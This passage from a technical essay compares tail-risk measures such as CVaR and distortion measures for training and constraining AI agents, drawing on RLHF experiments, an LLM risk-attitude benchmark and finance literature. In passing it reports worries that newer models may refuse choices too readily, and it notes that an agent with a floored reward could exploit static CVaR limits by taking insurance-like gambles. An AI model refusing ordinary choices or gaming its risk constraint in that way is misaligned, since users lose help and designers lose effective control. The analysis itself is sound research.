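| Chance of non-positive sentiment, worst 20% | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Chance of non-positive sentiment, worst 80% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity, worst 20% | 0.105 | 0.292 |
| Toxicity, worst 80% | 0.086 | 0.094 |

On the film reviews, the tail was much better and the average somewhat worse, as expected, although the standard deviations are about 0.25. The other two tasks showed no such trade-off, and the model trained on the worst 10% did better even on the worst 80%. With perfect training this should hardly happen, because the other model was trained on nearly that objective. Some of the advantage on the harm task may therefore come from the training algorithm's behaviour rather than the objective. The comparison also lacks a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

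Liu and colleagues' objective has a subtler limit, because it calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts always get an answer with a loss of 100 and the rest always get answers with no loss. The CVaR at 10% of all answers pooled is 10, but the average of the separate CVaRs is 1, the same as the expected loss. A model trained this way is risk-averse about the answers to each prompt but risk-neutral about rare, dangerous prompts.

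### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds on Safe RLHF, a method that scores helpfulness and harm separately and maximises helpfulness subject to a ceiling on average harm. Because the ceiling applies to the average, very safe answers can offset very harmful ones. The paper's replacement, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), pools the answers to all prompts and compares the new model's harm scores with the starting model's, quantile by quantile. It adds up the improvements, weighting each quantile, and requires the total to reach a set amount. Equal weights correspond to average harm, and the other choices of weight cover the spectral risk measures.

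The training signal is a credit for each answer, which the published formula gives for every quantile the answer's cost does not exceed, in proportion to that quantile's weight. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, the safest 90% of answers can all receive full credit, and the rest receive less credit the higher their cost ranks. The worst answer in a batch therefore receives no credit whether its cost is 50 or 5,000, whereas the threshold method in the previous section would penalise the larger cost far more heavily.

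The requirement also counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. Suppose the starting model has a cost of 50 throughout its worst 10% of answers. In the new model, the worst 2% of answers have a cost of 150 and the next 8% have a cost of 35. The weighted improvement is 0.8 × 15 = 12, more than the 10 that Chittepu and colleagues require, yet the CVaR has risen from 50 to 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 150 = 58. They prove that the chosen risk measure must fall by the set amount if the new model is no worse at any quantile. They also say that the deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training, though a designer worried about the worst 2% would want to check this.

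The researchers tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, using questions from the BeaverTails safety dataset and three runs per method. The starting model gave safe answers 55% of the time, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. The table compares the RAD versions with Safe RLHF. A negative change means less harm, and the last column gives results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts they did not use in training.

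| RAD weighting | Safe answers | Change in its own risk measure | Change in average harm | HarmBench wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | −56.6 ± 10.4 | +12.5 ± 2.8 | 29% / 25% |
| Exponential | 96% | −22.2 ± 10.0 | −8.2 ± 11.0 | 28% / 20% |
| Wang | 96% | −27.9 ± 15.0 | −5.7 ± 5.0 | 25% / 26% |
| Power | 96% | −9.5 ± 8.7 | +3.5 ± 6.3 | 30% / 21% |
| Linear (worse of two draws) | 94% | +0.5 ± 11.6 | +7.3 ± 7.6 | 34% / 29% |
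| Equal | 92% | −7.9 ± 11.2 | −7.9 ± 11.2 | 38% / 40% |
| VaR | 88% | +3.0 ± 10.9 | +66.1 ± 46.7 | 40% / 32% |

(The researchers did not normalise the weights, so the sizes in the third column aren't comparable from row to row.)

Training with CVaR clearly reduced tail harm and raised average harm, as its supporters would predict, and the model's answers also scored as less helpful than Safe RLHF's. The best result in the study came from the exponential and Wang versions, which reduced their risk measures without measurably worsening average harm or helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD models in general as safer than both baselines, but the equal and VaR versions gave fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF.

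The scoring model that guided training also evaluated most of these results. HarmBench is a better test because a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the answers. All the RAD versions easily beat the starting model there, but so did Safe RLHF. The power version has the most convincing lead over Safe RLHF, while CVaR's lead is well within the variation between runs.

### How rare were the harms?

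After RAD training with CVaR, about 3% of answers were still unsafe. That is a good result for a chatbot, but it means the researchers were working with failures that appeared dozens of times per thousand answers. A harm with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 answers. If it doesn't appear, a CVaR calculated from those answers is the same as if the harm were impossible, however small alpha is.

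Training against common harms might still make rare ones less likely, if the two have similar causes. The HarmBench results are some evidence for this, since the prompts were new to the models. But someone had still thought of those prompts, and the advantage over averaging was small.

The losses in these experiments are also poor measures of how large a harm is. Chittepu and colleagues' harm score comes from pairs of answers in which annotators picked the more harmful one. The gap between two scores represents the logarithm of the odds that an annotator would pick one answer over the other. If 95% would pick answer A, the gap is about 2.9, and if 99.9% would, it is about 6.9. Nearly everyone would agree that instructions for a massacre are worse than an insult, so the gap would be large, but it would measure their agreement, not the number of deaths. The toxicity scores have a similar problem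 because they measure a classifier's confidence that a text is toxic. Averaging the worst scores therefore doesn't give the average size of the worst harms, and these experiments can't show how a tail objective handles a loss a million times larger than usual.

In robotics, Eom and Ersal allow for losses that nobody has observed by adding to their planner's calibration data an imaginary case with the largest possible loss and the largest weight. The planner limits a spectral risk measure while steering a simulated vehicle around obstacles. They report in their abstract that it was safer and computed faster than an existing risk-aware planner when the assumed uncertainty was wrong. The system is a planner rather than a trained agent, and the method requires a known upper limit on the loss.

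Including the imaginary case also means the planner can need far more data. Under CVaR at 5%, that case has a weight of 20, while real observations have an average weight of about 1. If the largest possible loss is 1,000 times the permitted risk, the planner needs roughly 20,000 observations to meet its limit, even if nothing ever goes wrong. If the loss is a million times the permitted risk, it needs about 20 million.

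### How current models handle risk

The language models in those experiments were small. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues tested much more capable ones in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a November 2026 preprint, but they used the models as developers had released them and did not train any on a tail objective.

Mikaelson and colleagues' basic question offers a model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing, and a smaller number of tokens for certain. They vary the certain amount to find where the model switches between the two. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 on their scale, and a lower figure means more caution. The switching point for OpenAI's full-sized models rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the gamble's expected value and choose whichever option is worth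 more. Older models also came closer to neutrality when the format made that calculation easier.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the exception, switching at 9.10 when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a person. It was also strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, in most of which the other leading models were close to neutral. The later Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, and the researchers worry that the newest models may be becoming either rigidly neutral or too prone to refuse.

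Some of this caution may have little to do with attitudes to risk. In one scenario, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the 14. Its explanation was that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight would catch its errors. An agent that thinks this way isn't turning down a good gamble, because it doesn't regard the prize as a prize. (Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice.)

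They also say that they have not separated risk attitudes from the value a model places on each extra token, and that choices at even odds can't show how a model weights unlikely events. When Opus 5 chose for a person, it switched at about 8 tokens. That fits a distortion that raises the weight on the bad outcome from 50% to 60%, as CVaR does at an alpha of 83%, but it fits equally well with undistorted probabilities and utility equal to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.76. Even if the distortion were the right explanation, a concave one that turns 50% into 60% could turn a 0.1% chance into anything from 0.12% to about 20%.

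In the tests with larger stakes, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. An agent that distorts probabilities in a fixed way and values money linearly would give up the same percentage of expected value at every size. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick roughly fit this pattern, staying close to risk-neutral throughout. The percentage given up rose from about 5% at $10 to 15% at $10 million for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

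A fixed distortion can't produce that growth by itself. Exponential utility would produce far too much, since an agent that gave up 5% at $10 would give up about 33% at $100. The growth might come from a gentler utility curve, habits copied from human writing, or caution that developers trained into the models. Mikaelson and colleagues don't claim to know which.

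## Indifference to scale

An agent that distorts probabilities in a fixed way and values losses linearly makes the same choice about a gamble whether the stakes are in dollars or millions of dollars. Its risk measure is positively homogeneous, so multiplying the stakes by any positive number changes the size of the measured risk but not its sign, which determines whether the agent accepts the gamble.

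Take the test gamble from the first section, with alpha at 5%, a 1% chance of harm L and a benefit of 0.3L otherwise:

CVaR = (0.01 × L − 0.04 × 0.3L) / 0.05 = −0.04L

The result is negative whatever L is, so the agent accepts a 1% chance of losing a dollar to gain 30 cents, and also a 1% chance of losing a city for a benefit worth 30% of the city. The city gamble gets the better score, so an agent choosing between the two would pick it. Lowering alpha to 1% would make the agent refuse the city gamble, but it would also refuse the one-dollar gamble.

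Positive homogeneity requires much more than the change of currency to which Majumdar and Pavone compared it. Converting dollars to cents multiplies the numbers by 100 without making anyone's losses larger, and other rules can accommodate this if their settings are converted too. For example, an agent with exponential utility and a risk-aversion setting of 0.01 in dollars makes the same choices in cents with a setting of 0.0001. Positive homogeneity keeps the settings fixed while the real stakes become 100 times larger.

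### Sensitivity to large losses

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) prove in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* that only one extreme distortion risk measure comes close to accepting small gambles and refusing their largest multiples. They compare two requirements, the stricter of which is sensitivity to losses, which means refusing every gamble that has any chance of a loss. They consider this too strict to be practical, since a bank that could never fail would have to charge its customers prohibitive fees. Sensitivity to large losses means only that each such gamble becomes unacceptable once it is scaled up enough.

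For a positively homogeneous measure, the two requirements are the same:

1. Suppose the measure ρ is sensitive to large losses, and let X be any gamble with some chance of a loss.
2. Then there is a multiple λ large enough that ρ(λX) > 0.
3. By homogeneity, ρ(λX) = λρ(X), so ρ(X) > 0 as well, and the agent refuses X at its original size.

In the other direction, an agent that refuses every gamble with a chance of a loss also refuses all their multiples.

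Every distortion risk measure is also translation invariant, so the only one that is sensitive to large losses is the worst-case measure, which would keep the self-driving car parked. To see this, let m be the worst loss that X can bring, and let c be any number below m. The gamble X − c still has some chance of a loss, so its risk is positive, and by translation invariance ρ(X) is greater than c. This holds for every c below m, so ρ(X) is at least m. By monotonicity it is also at most m, so it equals m.

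Herdegen and colleagues expected that value-at-risk would fail, but they call the failure of expected shortfall (CVaR) more surprising, because people often think of CVaR as sensitive to the tail. Their example has the same form as the test gamble, with a harm of 1. At an alpha of 5%, a gain of 0.25 offsets a 1% chance of that harm, so the city gamble passed with a gain of 0.3.

VaR fails more crudely, because it gives a 1% chance of a loss a score of zero however large the loss is, even when there is nothing to gain. CVaR counts that loss but lets gains in other outcomes offset it. Herdegen and colleagues doubt that a measure of tail risk should allow this, because the gains and losses occur in different futures.

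Exponential utility gives the desired sensitivity to scale. An agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 accepts an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1/3, but refuses the gamble once both stakes are multiplied by more than about 1.83.

### The same caution about trifles

Homogeneity also applies to refusals. Suppose a designer worried about rare disasters chooses the distortion g(p) = √p, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into one in a thousand. It also turns a 50% chance into 70.7%. For an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 2.40, the measured risk is

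0.7071 × 1 − 0.2929 × 2.40 = 0.004

The agent refuses, although the gamble gains 0.70 on average. It also refuses when the stakes are pennies, and accepts only if the gain is at least 2.42 pence for every penny at risk.

A better-shaped distortion can reduce this problem. For example, suppose a measure gives 99% of its weight to the ordinary expected loss and 1% to the CVaR at an alpha of one in a million. An agent using this measure will accept an even-odds bet if the possible gain is about 1.02 times the possible loss, yet the measure still multiplies the weight of a one-in-a-million harm by about 10,000. But a distortion can separate losses only by how rare they are, not by how large, so the measure does this for every harm that is this unlikely. The agent therefore requires just over a cent to take a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a one-dollar cup.

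Economists have a reason to like indifference to scale. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that expected utility has the opposite problem, because an agent that turns down small favourable bets must also turn down absurdly favourable large ones. Results that show what modest caution about small bets implies for large ones are called calibration results. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) strengthens Rabin's result.

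Suppose an agent would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth in a $20,000 range. Each refusal implies that an extra dollar is worth at most 100/110 as much to the agent once it is $210 richer. The range contains about 95 such steps, so an extra dollar at the top is worth less than one eight-thousandth of what it is worth at the bottom. An agent at the bottom must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or winning $10 million. If the range is $30,000, an agent at the top must refuse a gamble with a 1,699 in 1,700 chance of winning $1 million and a 1 in 1,700 chance of losing $30,000.

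Safra and Segal point out that Yaari's agent can avoid this trap because it values money linearly. With the square-root distortion, it turns down the bet on $110 but accepts an even chance of losing $3,450 once the prize is above about $8,330. Most people would find that more sensible than refusing the same bet with a $10 million prize. But linearity also means that, at given odds, the agent requires the same ratio of gain to loss whether it could lose a dollar or a city.

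Rabin's calibration problem returns under rank-dependent utility, which adds a curved utility function to the distortion. *Calibration results for rank-dependent expected utility* (Neilson, 2001) extends the calibration argument to this theory. When the distorted weight on losing is exactly one half, which for the square root means a 25% chance of losing, the arithmetic for the utility function is the same as in Rabin's argument.

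Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, in *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, apply calibration to distorted probabilities, including those in Yaari's theory. A small example shows how refusals can add up along the probability scale. In this example, an agent faces ten equally likely cases, ranked from best to worst. Two neighbouring cases pay 1 each, all the better ones pay 3 and all the worse ones pay nothing. The agent can change the pair so that one case pays 3 and the other pays nothing, which raises the average payoff.

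If Yaari's agent refuses this change wherever the pair is in the ranking, each case must have more than twice the weight of the case just above it. The best five cases then have about 3% of the weight together, and the agent refuses a gamble with equal chances of losing 1 and gaining 32. This problem applies mainly to steep distortions, because the square-root agent refuses the change only when the pair is at the very bottom.

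Safra and Segal's method does not cover rank-dependent theories, which they say require a separate argument about agents that already bear other risks. Those risks affect how an agent treats small bets. Suppose the square-root agent will lose between 0 and 1,000 on its other business, with every amount equally likely, and it measures the risk of its total loss. Adding an independent bet with an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 2.40 now lowers the measured risk by about 0.65, so the agent accepts. It treats the bet almost as a risk-neutral agent would, because the bet hardly changes which outcomes are the worst.

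Measuring total loss therefore gives the agent some caution that grows with the stakes. But this works only for gambles that it would refuse on their own. If X is acceptable on its own and Y stands for everything else the agent is exposed to, subadditivity and homogeneity together give

ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y)

Adding any multiple of the city gamble to the agent's other business can't increase its measured risk.

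### Scaling up under a risk limit

The examples so far fix the size of the gamble. An agent that can choose the size tends towards extremes. Suppose it can take any number of units x of the test gamble, up to some maximum, and keep the rest of its resources safe. With a benefit of 0.3L, its score is −0.04Lx, so it takes as much as it can. With a benefit of 0.2L, its score is +0.04Lx, so it takes nothing. It switches at a benefit of 0.25L. An agent with exponential utility, whatever its degree of risk aversion, would take only about 5% more of the gamble at 0.3L than at 0.2L.

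Brandtner (2013), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk, spectral risk measures and (non-)diversification in portfolio selection problems*, finds the same pattern among investors. When a risk-free asset is available, an investor with spectral preferences never does best by diversifying, and without one the investor diversifies only to a limited extent. Spectral measures reward diversification through subadditivity, which favors combining risks that partly offset each other, but a safe asset doesn't offset anything. The risk of a mixture of safe and risky assets is the weighted average of their separate risks, so holding only the safe asset or only the risky ones is always at least as good as mixing them.

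If x has no maximum, the agent has no best choice. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2022) studies an investor who maximises expected return while a regulator limits the measured risk ρ. Each unit of the test gamble adds 0.287L to the expected gain and subtracts 0.04L from the measured risk, so the limit becomes easier to meet as the investor adds units. Herdegen and Khan use the term ρ-arbitrage when no portfolio is efficient because the investor can always improve on it according to expected return and ρ. This is a wider problem than ordinary arbitrage, which is a trade that costs nothing and cannot lose. In the strong form of ρ-arbitrage, which the test gamble produces, expected return rises and measured risk falls, both without limit.

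*Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) shows that regulators cannot rule this out in advance with any positively homogeneous measure except the worst-case measure, even in a market without ordinary arbitrage. Whether it occurs depends on which gambles the market offers, which regulators usually don't know when they set their limits.

A regulator's deposit requirement can also fail to limit the size of a risky position. Santos and colleagues review a result about firms that may hold their deposits in shares instead of cash. If the regulator still insists on comonotone additivity, it must, under mild conditions, accept a firm that sells any number of borrowed shares and keeps the cash, even though the firm loses money whenever the shares rise.

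### Traders whom the limits do not restrain

The investor in those studies cares about average returns. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) instead consider a trader who hardly cares about extreme losses. A trader who bankrupts a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, so losing $10 billion is not much worse for the trader than losing $1 billion. Armstrong and Brigo represent this with a utility curve that flattens as losses grow, and prove that in many standard market models, an expected-shortfall limit does not change the best expected utility such a trader can achieve.

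The trader does this by selling protection against rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1%, and buyers will pay 3 cents, 30 times the average payout, for a promise of one dollar if it happens. CVaR at 5% multiplies the event's probability by 20, so it values the promise at 2 cents. The measured risk of each contract is 2 − 3 = −1 cent, so the trader can sell any number of them without reaching the limit. At a price of 1.5 cents, each contract would add 0.5 cents of risk, and enough sales would reach the limit.

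Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, turn this into a general condition for complete markets, where traders can buy or sell any payoff. Expected shortfall at alpha allows ρ-arbitrage exactly when the market prices some events at at least 1/alpha times their probability. In the standard Black–Scholes model of option prices, the ratio of price to probability has no upper limit, so expected shortfall allows ρ-arbitrage at every alpha.

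The result is different in a market where returns follow normal distributions and traders can't buy protection against particular events. At an alpha of 1%, ρ-arbitrage would require an expected excess return of about 2.67 standard deviations, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic over a year or less. The danger arises when someone will pay the agent well to take on rare losses.

They also looked for such trades in real prices. They took five days of quotes from February 2014 for S&P 500 options that expired that March, and calculated the smallest alpha at which a ρ-arbitrage existed. With a probability model fitted to the option prices, this alpha was below 0.01% every day. With a model fitted to past returns, it was never above 0.39%, so an expected-shortfall limit at 1% would have failed in every case. The test covers only one week and assumes that a trader can buy any quantity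 at the quoted price. The second model's results were also unstable. Two runs for the same day gave 0.29% and less than 0.01%.

Suppose a risk manager's dislike of losses grows even slightly faster than the losses. Armstrong and Brigo show that this manager's expected utility falls without limit as the trader scales up a ρ-arbitrage that isn't an ordinary arbitrage. They attribute the problem to positive homogeneity, which appeals to regulators because limits in proportion to size seem to treat large and small banks fairly. Armstrong and Brigo think institutions should face stricter limits as they grow, partly because larger ones should be better at managing risk.

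*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) points out that all these results concern a static limit, which applies once to the final outcome, and reports that the situation is very different with dynamic limits.

An artificial agent could be in the trader's position if its reward has a floor, because once the reward reaches that floor, a larger disaster doesn't reduce it further. A designer who added a static CVaR limit as a safeguard would then have to check whether the agent could find actions that work like selling insurance.

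### Where the agent cannot scale up

Herdegen and colleagues also prove, in CVaR's favour, that among gambles with no expected gain, CVaR is sensitive to large losses at every alpha below 1. This is because CVaR is strictly higher than the expected loss whenever the outcome is uncertain. But a risk-neutral agent already refuses every gamble with a negative expected value, so within this group CVaR adds only the refusal of gambles that exactly break even. An agent is more likely to be tempted by a catastrophic gamble with a large expected gain, and the city gamble's expected gain is 28.7% of the city's value.

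CVaR still rules out many reckless gambles that have a positive expected value. When the harm is rare, the agent requires a benefit of roughly pL/alpha, which is 20 times the expected harm at an alpha of 5%. But an agent that designs medicines or runs a power grid may have plenty of options whose benefits are more than 20 times the expected harm, and the required ratio stays the same as the harm grows.

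Limits on what the agent can do help more. ρ-arbitrage needs unlimited quantities, which Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge is an idealisation. A warehouse robot, for example, can act only within its warehouse. An agent will still take a favourable gamble as far as its limits allow, so the size of the possible disaster depends on how much power its owners have given it. These limits are more reassuring for a robot arm than for software that can acquire money or computing power.

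The benefits of a gamble may also grow more slowly than its harms. Suppose that at scale s the harm is s and the benefit is 0.3 × s^0.9, with alpha still at 5% and p at 1%. The CVaR agent's best scale is about 2.2, and it refuses anything above about 6.2. A risk-neutral agent would choose a scale of more than 100 trillion. CVaR is a large improvement under these conditions, even though it does not become more cautious as the scale grows. But if the benefit grew in proportion to the harm, at 0.3 × s, the CVaR agent would increase the scale without limit.

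A designer can also add a scale that the risk measure itself lacks, by using CVaR only to cap harm and leaving benefits to a separate objective. At an alpha of 5%, a 1% chance of harm L has a CVaR of 0.2L. A ceiling of $1 million then rules out any harm above $5 million at that probability, however much the agent stands to gain. This would stop the city gamble, but it would still allow a one-in-a-million chance of a $50 billion loss, because the CVaR of that harm is also $1 million.

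## Linear valuation of losses and the option of a curved cost scale

An agent that minimises CVaR at an alpha of 1% gives the same score, $1 million, to a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $10 million. CVaR is the ordinary average of losses in the worst 1% of cases, so the agent is risk-neutral about the outcomes that worried its designer.

Some other distortions score the rarer, larger loss as worse. The square-root distortion turns 1% into 10% and 0.1% into about 3.16%, so it scores the two risks at $100,000 and about $316,000. A risk with a single possible loss L, of probability p, scores g(p)L. If two such risks have the same expected loss, the one with the higher ratio g(p)/p scores worse. For a concave g this ratio never falls as p shrinks, and for a strictly concave g, one with no straight stretches, it always rises. CVaR's g is a straight line below alpha,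 so it scores the two risks equally. The complaint is therefore strong against CVaR but fails against strictly concave distortions.

A narrower complaint is that every distortion risk measure scores a set of outcomes, ranked from best to worst, as a weighted sum of their losses. The weights depend only on probabilities and ranks, so an extra dollar of loss in a given outcome adds the same amount to the score whether that outcome already costs a thousand dollars or a billion, as long as the ranking stays the same.

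Take two bad outcomes, each with a probability of 0.5%. One costs 100 and the other costs nothing. The square-root measure is 7.07. Each unit of loss that the agent can shift from the first outcome to the second lowers the score by 0.041, until both cost 50 and the score is 5. The first unit, which brings the worst loss down from 100 to 99, helps exactly as much as the last, which brings it down from 51 to 50. Someone who fears large losses as such would say that the first unit matters more. (CVaR at 1% is 50 throughout, so its agent sees no point in shifting anything.)

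The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared hazards that all have an expected toll of 200 deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses three of them, and the table adds a fourth, the 1-in-100,000 chance.

| Hazard | CVaR at 1% | Square-root measure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths for certain | 200 | 200 |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 400 | 283 |
| 1-in-100,000 chance of 20 million deaths | 20,000 | 63,000 |
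| 1-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The square-root agent would remove the last hazard first because it overstates that hazard's small probability. Sunstein would also have a government remove it first, but his reason is that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. No distortion risk measure applied to the number of deaths can represent this, because any such measure scores a certain loss of 200 million at exactly a million times a certain loss of 200.

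### Whether one disaster should count for more than many accidents

Economists who study public risks disagree about whether an agent should have either attitude. Rheinberger and Treich call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same average but is more spread out, and they define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out one. Their definition generalises the first of the four meanings in the first section. Agents with strictly concave distortions have this preference, and CVaR agents have it in part.

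The US President and Vice President do not travel together. If any flight has a 1% chance of crashing, flying together gives a 1% chance that both die. Flying separately gives a 1.98% chance that one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do, so the expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way. Separate flights are better by the square-root measure (0.15, against 0.20 for flying together) and by CVaR at an alpha of 1% (1.01 against 2). At an alpha of 5%, though, CVaR is 0.4 in both cases, because all the possible deaths fall within the worst 5% of outcomes.

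For a family, the opposite choice can make sense. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined four relatives who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. Each person has a 25% chance of dying however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, nobody is left to grieve. Schelling thought they should fly together. The square-root measure, applied to deaths, is 1 for separate planes and 2 for a shared one, so an agent minimizing it would put them on separate planes.

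Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proves that there is a general conflict between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk fairly. If two people face independent chances p and q of dying, making p and q more equal while keeping their sum fixed raises pq, the chance that both die. It also raises the chance that neither dies, 1 − (p + q) + pq, by the same amount. The fairer arrangement is therefore more catastrophic, and anyone who prefers it for its effect on the number of deaths must be risk-seeking.

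Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment by Keller and Sarin that tests the conflict. In it, a hundred islanders need a scarce serum. If everyone gets the same low dose, each has a 10% chance of dying. If half the islanders get all the serum, their chance is 5% and everyone else's is 15%. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose to share the serum equally. An agent that scored deaths with a strictly concave distortion would give all the serum to half the islanders.

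Disasters often kill people through a common cause, so people's risks of dying aren't independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* criticises Keeney's result on this ground. It also derives conditions under which more equity and more correlation between two people's risks still produce a more catastrophic situation.

Most surveys have found little catastrophe aversion among the public. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 point to a preference for the more catastrophic option, three point to the opposite preference and three are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

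One of the three exceptions was an early reply to Keeney, also titled *Equity and Public Risk*. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether society should accept the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 or expose each member to an independent 1% risk of death. The second option carries a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

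These answers are hypothetical, and most concern fewer than 1,000 deaths. They also depend on wording. In one problem about an epidemic, 72% of people chose the safe programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 78% chose the risky one when they were described as deaths. Some likely causes of the answers, such as people's inability to feel the difference between large numbers, are poor guides for a machine. Fairness is a better reason, but it concerns who bears the risk, which a measure of total deaths leaves out whether or not it distorts probabilities.

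A catastrophe-averse agent can also act against the wishes of everyone it serves. In Rheinberger and Treich's terms, welfare functions that respond to catastrophes violate the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers an option, society should choose it. For example, a village of 100 people might face a 1% chance of an explosion that kills them all, and an agent could replace this with a separate 1.1% risk of death for each villager. Villagers who care only about their own survival would all object. The square-root agent would still make the change, because its score falls from 10 to about 2.

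The agent's defenders could say that the end of a village is worse than 100 deaths. Ordinary accidents leave people who can treat the injured and rebuild, and Rheinberger and Treich point out that an extreme event may destroy the courts and insurers that normally deal with losses. This is a good argument for a curved scale of harm, but it does not support distorted probabilities because it is about how bad outcomes are.

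The welfare function in Bommier and Zuber (2008), *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, is curved in this way. In Rheinberger and Treich's simplified version, each person has a value of 1 if alive and 0 if dead, and ε sets how much less each further survivor adds. With ε at 0.1, the first survivor adds 1 and the second adds 0.9. A coin toss that leaves both people alive or both dead is then worth half of 1.9, or 0.95, while the certain death of exactly one is worth 1. The function therefore ranks the single certain death above the coin toss, using the true probabilities throughout.

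### Moving the curve into the loss

A designer can combine a curve of this kind with a distortion risk measure. The measure is linear in its inputs, but the designer chooses those inputs.

The reply goes back to Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, who proposed the four coherence axioms in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They knew that a very large holding can be riskier than its size suggests, because the owner may be unable to sell it quickly without driving down the price. They included the cost of a difficult sale in the holding's future value, then applied the risk measure to that value.

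Scandolo and Acerbi (2011), in *Liquidity and coherent risk measures*, develop the idea. They accept that doubling a portfolio should often more than double its risk. But in an illiquid market the value of the doubled portfolio is less than twice the original value, so even a coherent measure of that value can more than double. For a mix of 36 US stocks, they compare the proceeds of selling everything at once with the value at the best available prices:

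| Size of portfolio | Cost of selling at once |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% |
| $10 million | 1.74% |
| $100 million | 11.23% |
| $1 billion | 14.78% |

When the portfolio grows by a factor of 1,000, the cost of selling it grows by a factor of about 73,000. The portfolio's risk, as a function of its holdings, is then convex and no longer positively homogeneous. It is also not translation invariant, since an extra dollar of cash lowers the risk by more than a dollar. Scandolo and Acerbi prefer this approach to building the curve into the risk measure, as the entropic risk measure does. They doubt that anyone could explain an entropic risk of 2,000 euros in plain words.

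*Star-shaped Risk Measures* (Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues, 2021) lets risk grow faster than the size of a loss within the measure itself. It requires only that multiplying a loss by a number greater than 1 multiplies its risk by at least that number. The motivating cases include clearing houses, which stand between traders and need to demand collateral that grows faster than a trader's position. If such a measure is also subadditive, doubling a loss exactly doubles its risk, so the surcharge on large positions disappears. Castagnoli and colleagues therefore give up subadditivity. A curved cost scale also lets risk grow faster than the size of a loss, so the choice between the two approaches is partly about whether to account for that growth in the costs or in the measure.

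It matters for artificial agents where the curvature is accounted for, because this determines who has to supply the curve. Scandolo and Acerbi could derive their curve from the list of orders in a stock market, but nobody publishes a similar list for harms.

Even an invented curve can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Let a harm of L dollars have the cost

c(L) = L + L²/K

where K is the harm at which each dollar counts double on average. Set K at $10 million, and leave benefits as they are. In the comparison that opened this section, the $1 million loss now costs $1.1 million and the $10 million loss costs $20 million. CVaR at 1% scores the two risks at $1.1 million and $2 million, so the agent is no longer neutral between them.

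The curve also deals with the gamble from the previous section, a 1% chance of harm L and otherwise a benefit of 0.3L. A CVaR agent with an alpha of 5% used to accept it at any size. With the curve, its score is

(0.01 × (L + L²/K) − 0.04 × 0.3L) / 0.05 = −0.04L + 0.2L²/K

This is lowest when L is a tenth of K and becomes positive when L passes a fifth of K.

| Agent | Preferred size of harm | Refuses above |
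|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5%, no curve | as large as possible | never |
| Risk-neutral, with curve | $143.5 million | $287 million |
| CVaR at 5%, with curve | $1 million | $2 million |

If the cost scale curves upward, doubling a loss in dollars more than doubles its cost. The proof that almost every distortion risk measure is insensitive to large losses therefore no longer applies to dollars, though it still holds for costs.

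### What the distortion still adds

An agent with both a curve and a distortion follows rank-dependent utility. The economist John Quiggin proposed this theory in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of it in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. For losses that are never negative, with no cost at zero, the combined score is

∫ c′(x) g(P(X > x)) dx, for x from 0 to infinity

where c′(x) is the slope of the cost curve at x. In the picture of a loss as a stack of layers, each layer now has two separate weights. The distortion sets one according to how likely the loss is to reach the layer, and the slope sets the other according to how high up the layer is.

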